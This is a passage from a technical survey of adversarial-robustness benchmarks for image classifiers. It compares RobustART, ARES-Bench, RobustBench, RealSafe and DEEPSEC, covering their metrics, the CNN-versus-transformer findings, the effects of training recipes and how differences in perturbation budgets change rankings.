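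System noise is also fairly easy to reduce. *SysNoise* (2023), a later and broader benchmark, reports that a ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method scored between 72.1% and 76.6% when tested with six methods. Another ResNet-50, trained with a randomly chosen method for each image, scored between 75.8% and 76.4%.

### Metrics

The main measure of adversarial robustness is worst-case attack robustness:

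worst-case attack robustness = (images labelled correctly both before and after every attack) / (images labelled correctly before any attack)

The numerator follows the same principle as AutoAttack. But the denominator leaves out images that the model misclassifies even without an attack, so the result is higher than robust accuracy as RobustBench defines it. For example, a model with 80% clean accuracy and 10% worst-case attack robustness has a robust accuracy of 8%.

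The choice of denominator can also change a ranking. Suppose model A has 60% clean accuracy and keeps 50% of its correct labels under attack, while model B has 80% clean accuracy and keeps 40%. Model A has the higher worst-case attack robustness (50% versus 40%) but the lower robust accuracy (30% versus 32%). This matters most when comparing adversarially trained models with ordinary ones, because their clean accuracies differ widely.

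The attacks use ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets of three sizes. For ℓ∞, the smallest budget is 0.5/255 and the middle one is 2/255. The main text and an appendix give different ℓ1 budgets, which makes the ℓ1 results hard to repeat.

For natural noise, RobustART uses four public test sets:

- ImageNet-C measures accuracy on corrupted pictures.
- ImageNet-P measures how often the label changes across a series of nearly identical pictures.
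- ImageNet-A measures accuracy on unmodified photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers.
- ImageNet-O tests whether a model can recognise that an object belongs to none of its classes.

Robustness to system noise is how well accuracy holds up across decoders and resizing methods. *RobustMQ* (2023), which tests networks stored with fewer bits per weight, measures it by the standard deviation of the resulting accuracies. The standard deviation reflects only consistency, so a classifier that scored 10% with every method would get a perfect result.

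### Findings

Tang and colleagues found that, among networks of comparable size, transformers were the most robust to adversarial noise, followed by MLP-Mixers and then CNNs. For natural and system noise, CNNs were the most robust, followed by transformers and then MLP-Mixers.

Networks within a family also differed a lot. WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 are both CNNs with similar sizes and clean accuracies, but the first had a worst-case attack robustness of 9.6% and the second 4.1%. Neither is robust in practice, but WideResNet-101-2 kept more than twice as many of its correct labels. Size and clean accuracy can't explain this difference, so the architecture probably does.

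For some lightweight CNNs, including versions of EfficientNet and MobileNet, neither a larger network nor extra training data improved robustness. This doesn't hold for every kind of noise. In *SysNoise*, all types of system noise combined lowered the accuracy of the smallest EfficientNet by 4.4 points and that of the largest by 2.3.

Tang and colleagues found that adversarial training helped transformers and MLP-Mixers against all three kinds of noise. It lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 18.5 points and that of ViT-B/16, a transformer, by only 6.5. This large difference may not be due to the architectures, though. Bai and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10.1 points for ResNet-50 and 10.3 for DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. They used a one-step form of adversarial training that needs less computation, with a budget of 4/255, so their figures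 aren't directly comparable with RobustART's.

Data augmentation, pre-training and AdamW had mixed effects in RobustART, and later experiments show that the benefits of the first two depend on the architecture and the pre-training dataset. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that adding heavy augmentation to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-T, a modern CNN, but by only 0.1 for the transformer ViT-S. Starting from an ordinarily trained ImageNet model instead of random weights improved all six of their networks, by 4.5 to 9.9 points. Starting from a model pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset gave no further benefit.

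### Rankings under very weak attacks

Most of the networks in RobustART's comparison of architectures had no adversarial training. Under attack at the smallest ℓ∞ budget, the ordinarily trained ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 22.3% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, or roughly 15% to 17% of all test images. At the middle budget, it classified almost none correctly. RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 is twice that middle budget.

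The ranking of undefended models therefore depends mostly on the smallest budget, 0.5/255. This is half the smallest step between pixel values, so rounding would remove most of the attack when the image is saved. A difference between two networks at this budget gives some indication of how close their decision boundaries lie to the images, but little indication of which network is safer against an attacker.

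The ranking also changes with the perturbation budget. DeiT is more robust than ResNeXt, a CNN, at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. Curves cross in the same way in RealSafe, and here they cross well below the budgets that researchers normally use.

Bai and colleagues found similar results with AutoAttack. At a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel-intensity step (1/255), DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255, both fell to 0%. Their result confirms RobustART's ranking for very small changes, but neither model withstands an ordinary attack.

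### How aligned was the training?

Tang and colleagues trained the CNNs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to all weights, and the transformers with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Any difference in robustness between the two families could therefore be partly due to the optimizer.

In transformers, the gradients of the attention layers differ greatly in size, so a single learning rate works poorly for them. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-S with a typical CNN recipe, including SGD, its clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points and its accuracy under PGD by 8.4. AdamW, the transformers' optimizer, lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by a point in ordinary training and made its adversarial training collapse.

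The rest of the shared recipe put some networks at a disadvantage too. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% clean accuracy with the shared recipe, 8.4 points below the 75.1% it reached with its own. A network trained this poorly may also be less robust. The ARES-Bench paper later raised this objection to aligned training.

The alternative is to train each architecture with the best recipe anyone has found for it. This comparison is more relevant in practice, but an architecture may score higher only because researchers have spent more time tuning it. Neither comparison is fair in every sense, so differences that appear under both are the most convincing.

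Singh and colleagues, two of whom designed AutoAttack, measured how much the training recipe affects robustness. Their basic recipe started from random weights, used light augmentation and ran for 50 epochs. Their improved recipe started from an ordinarily trained model, used heavy augmentation and ran for 300 epochs. They also changed the first part of each network, which cuts the picture into patches, replacing it with a few convolutional layers called a convolutional stem. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. All the networks were trained only against ℓ∞ changes.

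| Network | ℓ∞ at 4/255, basic recipe | ℓ∞ at 4/255, improved recipe | ℓ2 at 2.0, improved recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 48.6% | 38.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 37.6% | 49.5% | 48.4% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 34.4% | 48.1% | 50.4% |

The improved recipe adds 11 to 14 points, more than the CNN's 5.3-point lead over the transformer under the basic recipe. With the improved recipe and the convolutional stem, a small change to the first layers, that lead shrinks to 1.4 points. A benchmark that used only the basic recipe would therefore report a much larger difference between the families.

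### Which findings have held up

#### Transformers and adversarial robustness

RobustART's claim that transformers resist attacks better than CNNs does not hold in general for adversarially trained networks. Bai and colleagues at first found that adversarially trained DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50. They then changed only ResNet-50's activation function, from ReLU to GELU, a smoother function that transformers normally use. ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 26.41% to 35.51%, compared with 35.50% for DeiT-S, so the transformer's apparent advantage had come from an activation function that any CNN can use.

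Liu, Tang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on RobustART, studied the effect of architecture again in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022), using 20 architectures. This time they trained every network with AdamW against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, then tested it with ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks as well, which were not used in training. The table shows five of the networks on CIFAR-10. The last column is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under every attack.

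| Network | Family | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Transformer | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| ViT | Transformer | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| WideResNet | CNN | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| ResNet | CNN | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| CvT | Transformer | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

CNNs do better against the attack used in training, and most transformers do better against the others. CvT is a clear exception and has the lowest combined score of all 20 networks. The combined ranking also depends on the budgets. The ℓ2 budget here is 1.5, three times RobustBench's, so the ℓ2 attack largely determines the final column. A smaller ℓ2 budget would give more weight to the ℓ∞ attack, against which CNNs do better.

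Liu and colleagues suggest that the best transformers generalise well because more of their weights are close to zero. They base this on a bound for linear classifiers. If the ℓp norm of the weights is at most Θ, training against attacks of size ε adds a term of at most

εΘ · d^(1 − 1/p) / √n

to a standard measure of how easily the classifier overfits, where d is the number of input values and n the number of training images. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so the factor containing d is about 55 when p = 2 but only 1 when p = 1. Limiting the ℓ1 norm tends to push many weights to zero, which is the link to sparse networks. PVTv2 and CoAtNet, the two networks with the best combined scores, do have the sparsest weights. But the bound applies to linear classifiers, and a correlation among trained networks can't show that sparsity causes the robustness.

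#### Corruptions and system noise

Bai and colleagues found evidence against RobustART's finding that CNNs resist natural noise better than transformers. They compared DeiT-S with several versions of ResNet-50 that had similar clean accuracy. On ImageNet-C, DeiT-S had a mean corruption error of 48.0 (lower is better), compared with 57.9 for ResNet-50 with its usual training recipe and 52.3 with the best recipe they found. Their accuracies on ImageNet-A were 12.2%, 3.2% and 6.3%, respectively.

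They also trained each network to imitate the other. ResNet-50 did not gain the robustness of DeiT-S, and DeiT-S stayed far more robust than the ResNet-50 it had learned from. The architecture is therefore a more likely cause of the difference than the training recipe, at least for these two networks. RobustART may have found the opposite because its transformers were poorly trained.

Newer CNNs have since caught up with transformers. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022), Pinto, Torr (who had also worked on RobustART) and Dokania found "no clear winner". They reported that ConvNeXt can be as robust as the best transformers, and sometimes more so. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that redesigned CNNs can outperform transformers on data that differ from the training data.

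For system noise, the order depends on the type of noise. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four networks lost in *SysNoise*, which trained each network with its own recipe. The figures for decoding and resizing are averages over several methods.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Decoding | Resizing | Colour conversion | All types combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 76.4% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 3.95 |
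| MobileNetV2-1.4 (CNN) | 75.8% | 1.01 | 1.65 | 0.10 | 5.04 |
| ViT-Small (transformer) | 81.6% | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 2.68 |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 81.3% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 1.21 | 4.93 |

The two transformers lose less accuracy than the CNNs from decoding and resizing, the two types of noise that RobustART tested, but more from colour conversion. *SysNoise* measures the drop from each model's own accuracy, so its results may not match RobustART's exactly. Still, they give little support to a general ranking that puts CNNs first.

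The evidence also conflicts on whether adversarial training helps against system noise. Wang and colleagues found that their strongest ℓ2 adversarial training cut the standard deviation across resizing methods from 2.27 points to 0.36, but it also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.6% to 54.3%. *SysNoise* reports that adversarial training made its CNNs lose more accuracy under most types of system noise, including resizing. In both cases the loss of clean accuracy far outweighs any likely benefit, and training with randomly chosen resizing methods works better.

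#### Differences within a family

The finding that similar networks can differ greatly in robustness has the best support. *Robust Principles* (2023) reports that a redesigned ResNet-50 was more robust after adversarial training than an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with 4.85 times as many weights. A convolutional stem adds very few weights to ConvNeXt-T, yet it raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by about ten points.

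Researchers have also extended RobustART's approach to networks adversarially trained from the start. *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* provides clean and robust accuracies for a large set of adversarially trained networks from a standard architecture-search collection. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) combines 40 pre-trained networks with two training losses, three ways of fine-tuning and six classification tasks. This avoids having to choose one recipe as the fair one, but it requires 1,440 combinations.

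### The platform since 2022

Tang and colleagues planned to keep extending RobustART, but the last clear signs of activity are from 2022. They revised the paper that January, and in September Liu and colleagues directed readers to the project's website for their 20 adversarially trained architectures. *SysNoise*, which followed in 2023, had its own code and website. RobustART is probably no longer maintained, and its published comparison predates ConvNeXt and most of the adversarially trained transformers now on RobustBench.

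## ARES-Bench (2023): curves for 55 ImageNet models

RobustART compared architectures mostly without adversarial training, and it came out before ConvNeXt. Liu, Dong and colleagues filled both gaps with ARES-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). Several of them had worked on RealSafe, and they named the benchmark after ARES, as that platform was later called. They kept RealSafe's robustness curves as the main measure but used AutoAttack to draw them. In their results, adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unusual, unattacked images, and the best modern CNNs come close to the best transformers.

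### Models and test sets

The benchmark covers 25 architectures, 13 CNNs and 12 transformers, most of them trained in more than one way. Of the 55 resulting models, 24 were trained normally on ImageNet and nine were first trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. Three were pretrained on unlabelled images, which is called self-supervised learning. The other 19 were adversarially trained. Liu and colleagues trained 12 of these with three-step PGD at 4/255 and took seven from earlier work.

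ARES-Bench measures natural robustness, which it defines as accuracy on images that no attacker has altered, on ten test sets. Three resemble the training data and seven differ from it. The table gives the results for Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows and merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper.

| Test set | Contents | Ordinary training | Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | Adversarial training |
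|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | The usual test photographs | 83.4 | 85.1 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs of the same kind | 72.3 | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| ImageNet-Real | ImageNet with revised labels | 87.6 | 89.1 | 83.4 |
| ObjectNet | Odd backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 25.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| ImageNet-A | Unusually hard photographs | 35.8 | 51.8 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet-V | Objects from viewpoints chosen to mislead | 20.2 | 22.7 | 11.8 |
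| ImageNet-C | Common corruptions | 45.6 | 56.4 | 39.3 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons and other renditions | 46.6 | 59.1 | 53.5 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Pictures repainted in another style | 17.9 | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 32.4 | 45.1 | 39.3 |
| Average | | 46.7 | 53.3 | 42.0 |

All the figures are accuracies in per cent except those for ImageNet-C. For ImageNet-C, the tester divides the model's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an old CNN, then averages the ratios and subtracts that average from 1. If a model mislabels 40% of foggy pictures and AlexNet mislabels 80%, the ratio for fog is 0.5.

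### The trade-off with natural robustness

Adversarial training lowered the ten-set average in every family except ViT, the original vision transformer, but its effect varied by set. Swin-B lost 22.7 points on ImageNet-A and gained about seven on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The last two sets keep an object's outline and change its texture, so the gains suggest that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. Liu and colleagues say so when they discuss these results, but their conclusion, contrary to their own figures, lists style changes among the shifts that such networks handle badly.

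The average also makes the trade-off look larger than it is for some networks, because it includes the three ordinary test sets. ResNet-152's overall average fell from 38.0 to 35.8, but its average on the seven shifted sets fell only from 21.5 to 20.9, so most of the change was the familiar loss of clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-B lost much more on the shifted sets, falling from 35.3 to 29.0.

ViT-B's average rose from 35.8 to 39.1 with adversarial training. Liu and colleagues conjecture that adversarial examples act as extra training data for an architecture with few built-in assumptions about images. A simpler explanation is that the ordinary ViT-B was poorly trained, as RobustART's ViTs were. Its clean accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 81.6% for T2T-14, a transformer a quarter of its size.

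ARES-Bench attacks only ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it can't show whether adversarial robustness holds when the data changes. *OODRobustBench* (Li et al., 2024) tested this and found that robustness falls sharply on unfamiliar data, although models that were more robust on familiar data tended to be more robust on unfamiliar data too.

### What pre-training changes

Pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised natural robustness for every network that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it. ViT-L gained the most, rising from 35.4 to 57.4, which put it level with the pre-trained ConvNeXt-L. ConvNeXt-L started at 51.0, so ViT-L's much larger gain is probably due partly to its low starting point.

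Self-supervised learning had mixed results. MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture, raised ViT-B's average from 35.8 to 48.1. MOCOv3 trains a network to produce similar representations of two altered copies of a picture, and it raised ResNet-50's average only from 34.1 to 34.2.

These gains may partly reflect what was in the additional data. *LAION-C*, a 2025 benchmark, argues that large web collections already contain blur, compression damage and most of the other corruptions in ImageNet-C, so ImageNet-C no longer tests models on unfamiliar corruptions. This argument applies most to models trained on far more web images than ImageNet-21K contains. Every model in ARES-Bench still did poorly on ObjectNet, where the best score was 31.6%.

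Pre-training helped much less against adversarial attacks. Without adversarial training, it made ViT more robust under AutoAttack but Swin less robust. The study is inconsistent about MAE pre-training, which made ViT less robust according to the main text but more robust according to an appendix. The discrepancy matters little, since all these undefended models are far less robust than the adversarially trained ones.

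### Adversarially trained CNNs and transformers

Liu and colleagues attacked 1,000 random validation images in the white-box tests. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ten of the 12 networks they trained adversarially.

| Network | Family | Weights (millions) | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 24 | 67.0% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 57 | 72.4% | 49.6% | 46.7% |
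| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 48 | 77.3% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 84 | 77.2% | 59.0% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 189 | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 21 | 70.7% | 47.5% | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 83 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 47 | 76.6% | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84 | 76.6% | 60.2% | 57.3% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 187 | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

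Swin-L's 62.3% was a record, well above the 49.6% of XCiT-L, the best earlier model in the comparison. But ARES-Bench's sample of images seems to have been slightly easy. RobustBench, which uses 5,000 images, lists Swin-L at 59.56%, XCiT-L at 47.60% and a ResNet-50 from 2020 at 34.96%, all two to three points lower than in ARES-Bench. The difference matters little for comparisons within ARES-Bench, but Swin-L's robust accuracy is probably just under 60%.

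Larger networks were more robust in every family. Wang later cited adversarial training of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as a sign that model size helps robustness, and then scaled up much further.

Whether transformers have an advantage depends on which CNN they are compared with. Swin-S beats ResNet-152 by nine points with fewer weights. Against ConvNeXt networks of almost the same size, Swin leads by 1.3, 0.5 and 2.2 points. If exactly one of the two networks is right on 100 of the 1,000 images, the standard error of the gap is one point, so chance could easily produce all of these leads except the 2.2-point one. ViT-B, also a transformer, is less robust than the smaller ConvNeXt-S.

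The comparison is also unfair to the ResNets. Liu and colleagues trained them for 95 epochs with SGD, and the ConvNeXts and transformers for 300 epochs with AdamW. SGD was a sensible choice because adversarial training of ResNet-50 with AdamW had collapsed in Bai and colleagues' experiments, but the shorter training is harder to justify. The new ResNet-50 scored 34.1%, while the 2020 version scored 36.9% on the same images.

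XCiT-L kept 55.7% accuracy under FGSM and 57.1% under PGD with 100 steps, which should have prompted a closer look. A one-step attack that does better than an iterative one is among Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 49.6%, which suggests that PGD was failing on this network, unless the PGD figure is a misprint.

The ℓ2 tests add little because their budget of 0.5 is small. By comparison, changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 6.1. Swin-L lost only five points under the ℓ2 version of AutoAttack.

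#### Transfer attacks

Liu and colleagues also ran five transfer attacks at 8/255, using each model in turn as the substitute. Among models without adversarial training, ViTs were the most resistant, and adversarial examples made on ConvNeXts fooled other models most often. Examples transferred better between similar architectures than between CNNs and transformers. Adversarial training also improved robustness to transfer attacks, and models that were more robust to white-box attacks generally did better.

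DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image, was the strongest attack against ordinary models, while plain MIM was the strongest against adversarially trained ones. Liu and colleagues infer that an attack on a robust model has to be strong on its own substitute model as well as transfer well.

### Which training techniques helped

Liu and colleagues then added training techniques to Swin-S one at a time.

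| Training of Swin-S | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.7% |
| + RandAugment (random changes such as shearing and contrast) | 49.7% |
| + Mixup | 54.9% |
| + label smoothing | 55.4% |
| + averaging of the weights over training steps | 55.6% |

Mixup blends two training pictures and their labels, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label in the same proportions. Mixup accounted for 5.2 of the 6.9 points gained. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the label's probability to the other classes, added 0.5 points, and weight averaging added 0.2. On 1,000 images, those last two gains are five images and two images, too few to be good evidence that either technique helped.

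Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, did not help at any of the three strengths tested. The strongest setting lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 53.7%. Earlier work on smaller datasets had found weight decay useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that heavy augmentation already prevents the overfitting that weight decay is meant to reduce.

This recipe may not suit other networks, since heavy augmentation hardly helped ViT-S in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

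Pre-training saved time more than it raised robustness. Swin-B reached 57.4% starting from ImageNet-21K weights and 57.3% from random ones, but the pre-trained network was already competitive after 100 epochs. Singh and colleagues saw much larger gains from pre-training, but long training may have erased the difference here. Weights from SimMIM, a method similar to MAE, gave 55.9%. Starting ViT-B from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, lowered its accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

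### Low frequencies and robustness

Low frequencies in an image carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine texture. Liu and colleagues filtered the high frequencies out of each image, then raised the cut-off until the network gave the correct label. A network's frequency bias is the average cut-off at which this happened, over the images it classifies correctly without the filter. A low value means the network can classify images using mainly broad shapes.

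Adversarial training lowered the value for every network compared, for example from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50 and from 28.1 to 21.6 for Swin-B. This fits the gains on sketches and repainted pictures.

Frequency bias does a poor job of explaining why one model is more robust than another, though Liu and colleagues also wanted to use it for that. Among the adversarially trained networks, ViT-B has the second-lowest frequency bias, 21.3, but is less robust than ConvNeXt-S, whose bias is 23.9. In the XCiT family, the bias rises from 23.8 to 25.7 as the networks get larger, and robustness also rises, from 43.1% to 49.6%. Adversarial training seems to commonly make models rely on coarse shapes, but this reliance can't be used to rank the models by robustness.

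### The dispute over transformers

RobustART found transformers more robust to attacks than CNNs, while *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk, 2021) found that transformers offered no additional robustness. Liu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the studies' use of different fixed perturbation budgets. They do not say what the budgets were and did not repeat either study at the other's budget.

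The explanation is still plausible. In Bai and colleagues' tests, an undefended transformer was more accurate than a CNN at a tiny budget, but both fell to 0% at 4/255. Someone testing only the tiny budget would therefore be correct to report an advantage, as would someone testing only 4/255 who reported none.

A curve settles a disagreement of that kind because it shows both budgets at once. But the studies also used different networks, and ARES-Bench's curves show that this choice matters even among transformers. Of its undefended models, ViT is the most robust to larger changes, while Swin-B, XCiT-L and T2T-24, which are also transformers, start with higher accuracy and lose it faster.

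The curves add less information for adversarially trained networks. Liu and colleagues report that the architectures keep a consistent order as the budget changes and that the curves for different training techniques are nearly parallel, so a single score at 4/255 would have given much the same ranking. They describe one exception, a ResNet-152 with noise-removing layers that its designers trained to withstand larger changes. It does worse than the ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-152 at 4/255 but better at 8/255.

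Researchers still disagree about how to train the networks before comparing them, and robustness curves cannot resolve that disagreement. RobustART used aligned training, which is meant to separate the effect of architecture from that of the training recipe. Liu and colleagues object that this produced inferior models and left out the best ones.

ARES-Bench supports both positions. Its best models are far more robust than any in RobustART's main comparison, so aligned training with a mediocre recipe is a poor guide to how robust an architecture can be. But its most informative result about architecture, the near tie between Swin and ConvNeXt, comes from networks trained with the same recipe. The much larger gap between Swin and ResNet is hard to interpret because their recipes differed.

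The near tie is good evidence that a network doesn't need attention to be robust. Liu and colleagues instead credit three features that ConvNeXt shares with modern transformers: splitting the image into patches at the start, processing larger areas at once, and using fewer activation and normalisation layers. They did not test these features separately. Singh and colleagues tested the first and found that robustness rose when they replaced the patch-splitting step with ordinary convolutional layers.

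### Publication and code

The *International Journal of Computer Vision* later published the study. Liu and colleagues also set up leaderboards on a Tsinghua University website and released their models through the ARES code repository. The thu-ml group, which runs the repository, asks users to cite the 2020 RealSafe paper and does not mention ARES-Bench on the front page. ecosyste.ms checked the repository in spring 2025 and found that the code had last changed on 15 October 2023 and that 14 user reports were still open.

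## The benchmarks side by side

All five platforms express robustness as a percentage, but their percentages come from different tests and often answer different questions.

| | DEEPSEC | RealSafe (ARES) | RobustBench | RobustART | ARES-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
| Question | Which defences work against known attacks? | How does accuracy fall as the attacker gets more budget or time? | Which eligible model is the most robust? | How do architecture and training techniques affect robustness? | How do architecture, pre-training and adversarial training affect robustness? |
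| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | ImageNet and variants | ImageNet and variants |
| Models | 13 defences | 16 | Over 120 evaluations by 2021 | 49 architectures and 1,200 sampled networks | 55 |
| Attacks | 16 | 15 | AutoAttack's four, plus outside attacks | Several, plus natural and system noise | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and five transfer attacks |
| ℓ∞ budgets | 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, up to 0.6 on MNIST | A continuous range | 8/255 on CIFAR, 4/255 on ImageNet | Three sizes, from 0.5/255 | A range, mainly 4/255 |
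| Attacks run on the defended model? | No | Yes, except transfer attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, except transfer attacks |
| How results are combined | Average over attacks | One curve per attack | Worst case for each image | Worst case for each image that was correct before the attack | Worst case for each image, drawn as a curve |
| Who runs the tests | Its designers | Its designers | Entrants, then the organisers | Its designers | Its designers |
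| New entries | Code by email | Open code, but a fixed published table | Yes, under three restrictions | Planned extensions | Public leaderboards |
| Last known activity | May 2019 | October 2023 | March 2025 | 2022 | October 2023 (code shared with ARES) |

None of the five shows clear signs of active development in 2026. RobustBench is still the usual point of comparison for new models, although its leading CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024.

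### One defence on three platforms

DEEPSEC, RealSafe and RobustBench all evaluate PGD training on CIFAR-10 but report very different scores. RealSafe also tests the same network with a transfer attack, which helps explain the differences.

| Platform | Network | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEEPSEC | Small network, retrained for 20 epochs | Replayed examples from 16 attacks, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 | 72.6% |
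| RealSafe | Wide ResNet-34-10, 87.3% clean accuracy | BIM transferred from TRADES, 8/255 | 70.2% |
| RealSafe | The same network | BIM run directly, 8/255 | 48.3% |
| RobustBench | Wide ResNet-34-10, 87.14% clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 44.04% |

The drop from 70.2% to 48.3% is the easiest difference to explain. The network, the budget and the test images are the same, so the 21.9 points come entirely from the difference between the attacks. In the direct attack, BIM follows the gradients of the network under attack. Dong and colleagues also gave the direct attack 20 iterations and the transferred one only 10, but this probably explains little of the drop, because going from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points in Mądry and colleagues' tests.

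DEEPSEC's 72.6% is close to RealSafe's transfer result, but this is partly a coincidence. DEEPSEC's ℓ∞ budgets were three and six times as large as RealSafe's, which should lower the score. However, its examples came from an undefended network, and in Mądry and colleagues' tests such examples fooled a robust network less often than examples from another robust network did. DEEPSEC's average also includes minimal-change attacks such as DeepFool.

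DEEPSEC and RealSafe also used different networks. DEEPSEC's scored higher, but the training mistakes that Carlini found probably made it less robust, so those mistakes can't easily explain the higher score.

DEEPSEC counts only images on which the attack fooled its undefended network, but this explains only a small part of the gap. RealSafe's undefended network labelled 92.6% of the test images correctly, and direct BIM fooled it on all of them. If RealSafe had counted only those images, the PGD-trained network's score would have risen from 48.3% to at most 52.2% (48.3 / 92.6). Most of the 24.3 points between DEEPSEC and RealSafe therefore probably come from replaying the attacks, but an exact breakdown would require attacking DEEPSEC's own network directly.

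The last step, from 48.3% to 44.04%, comes mainly from a stronger attack. RealSafe's BIM takes 20 steps, each 15% of the budget, while Auto-PGD takes 100 steps and adjusts their size. With the same cross-entropy loss as BIM, Auto-PGD leaves RobustBench's network with 44.75% accuracy. The change to Auto-PGD therefore accounts for about 3.6 of the 4.3 points, and AutoAttack's other three attacks account for the remaining 0.7. The two networks may have different weights, since their clean accuracies differ by 0.16 points, but such a small difference suggests that the weights matter much less than the attack.

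PGD training's rank changed even more than its score. It came second of RealSafe's eight CIFAR-10 models under direct BIM, but 75th of 95 in the copy of the 2024 RobustBench leaderboard on *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website. Most of the 74 models above it did not exist when Dong and colleagues ran their tests.

### Choices behind the disagreements

#### Breadth and reliability

RealSafe covers attackers with four levels of access, targeted and untargeted attacks, and two norms. It tests defences even under threat models that their designers never claimed they could withstand. Dong and colleagues say they wanted a comprehensive picture and did not mean to contradict earlier results. But they used the same attack settings for every defence and left the effect of those settings to future work. Tuning each attack to each model would have taken a great deal of work with so many combinations.

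RobustBench covers far less, but outside researchers can examine individual entries more closely with their own attacks.

Croce and colleagues mention another leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy under RayS, an attack by Chen and Gu that needs only the predicted label. RayS doesn't depend on useful gradients, so it can run on nearly any model, including those that RobustBench would reject. But Croce and colleagues report that the leaderboard's scores tend to be too high, even compared with those in the defences' original papers.

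#### One budget or a curve

One score is often enough to compare adversarially trained networks, since their ranking in ARES-Bench mostly stayed the same as the perturbation budget changed. A curve across budgets is more useful for undefended models or models trained with different budgets.

Even a tiny difference in budget can affect a model's rank on a leaderboard. RobustBench tests TRADES and a few other models at 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314). Dong and colleagues list 0.031 as the training budget for TRADES. In RealSafe, TRADES had 56.8% accuracy under BIM at 8/255 and would fall to 50% at about 0.037. At that rate, accuracy drops roughly 1.2 points for each extra 0.001, so the smaller budget would raise it by a little under half a point. Some methods on the leaderboard are separated by less than that.

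On ImageNet the budgets differ much more. When Dong and colleagues varied the number of attack iterations, they fixed the ℓ∞ budget at 16/255, four times RobustBench's. Their ℓ2 budget was √0.001, measured after dividing the length of the change by the square root of the number of pixel values. For a 224-by-224 colour image, this allows an ordinary ℓ2 length of about 12.3, nearly 25 times the 0.5 that ARES-Bench later used. ℓ2 robustness results on ImageNet may therefore not be comparable between studies.

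RobustBench publishes scores at one budget per task, but its users can draw their own curves of accuracy against budget by downloading a model and running AutoAttack at other budgets. The main obstacle is computation, because each additional budget needs another full run.

#### Open entry and restrictions

RobustBench's restrictions make its ranking more reliable, but they exclude randomised defences and defences that alter the input image. RealSafe includes both kinds, so researchers can test them there.

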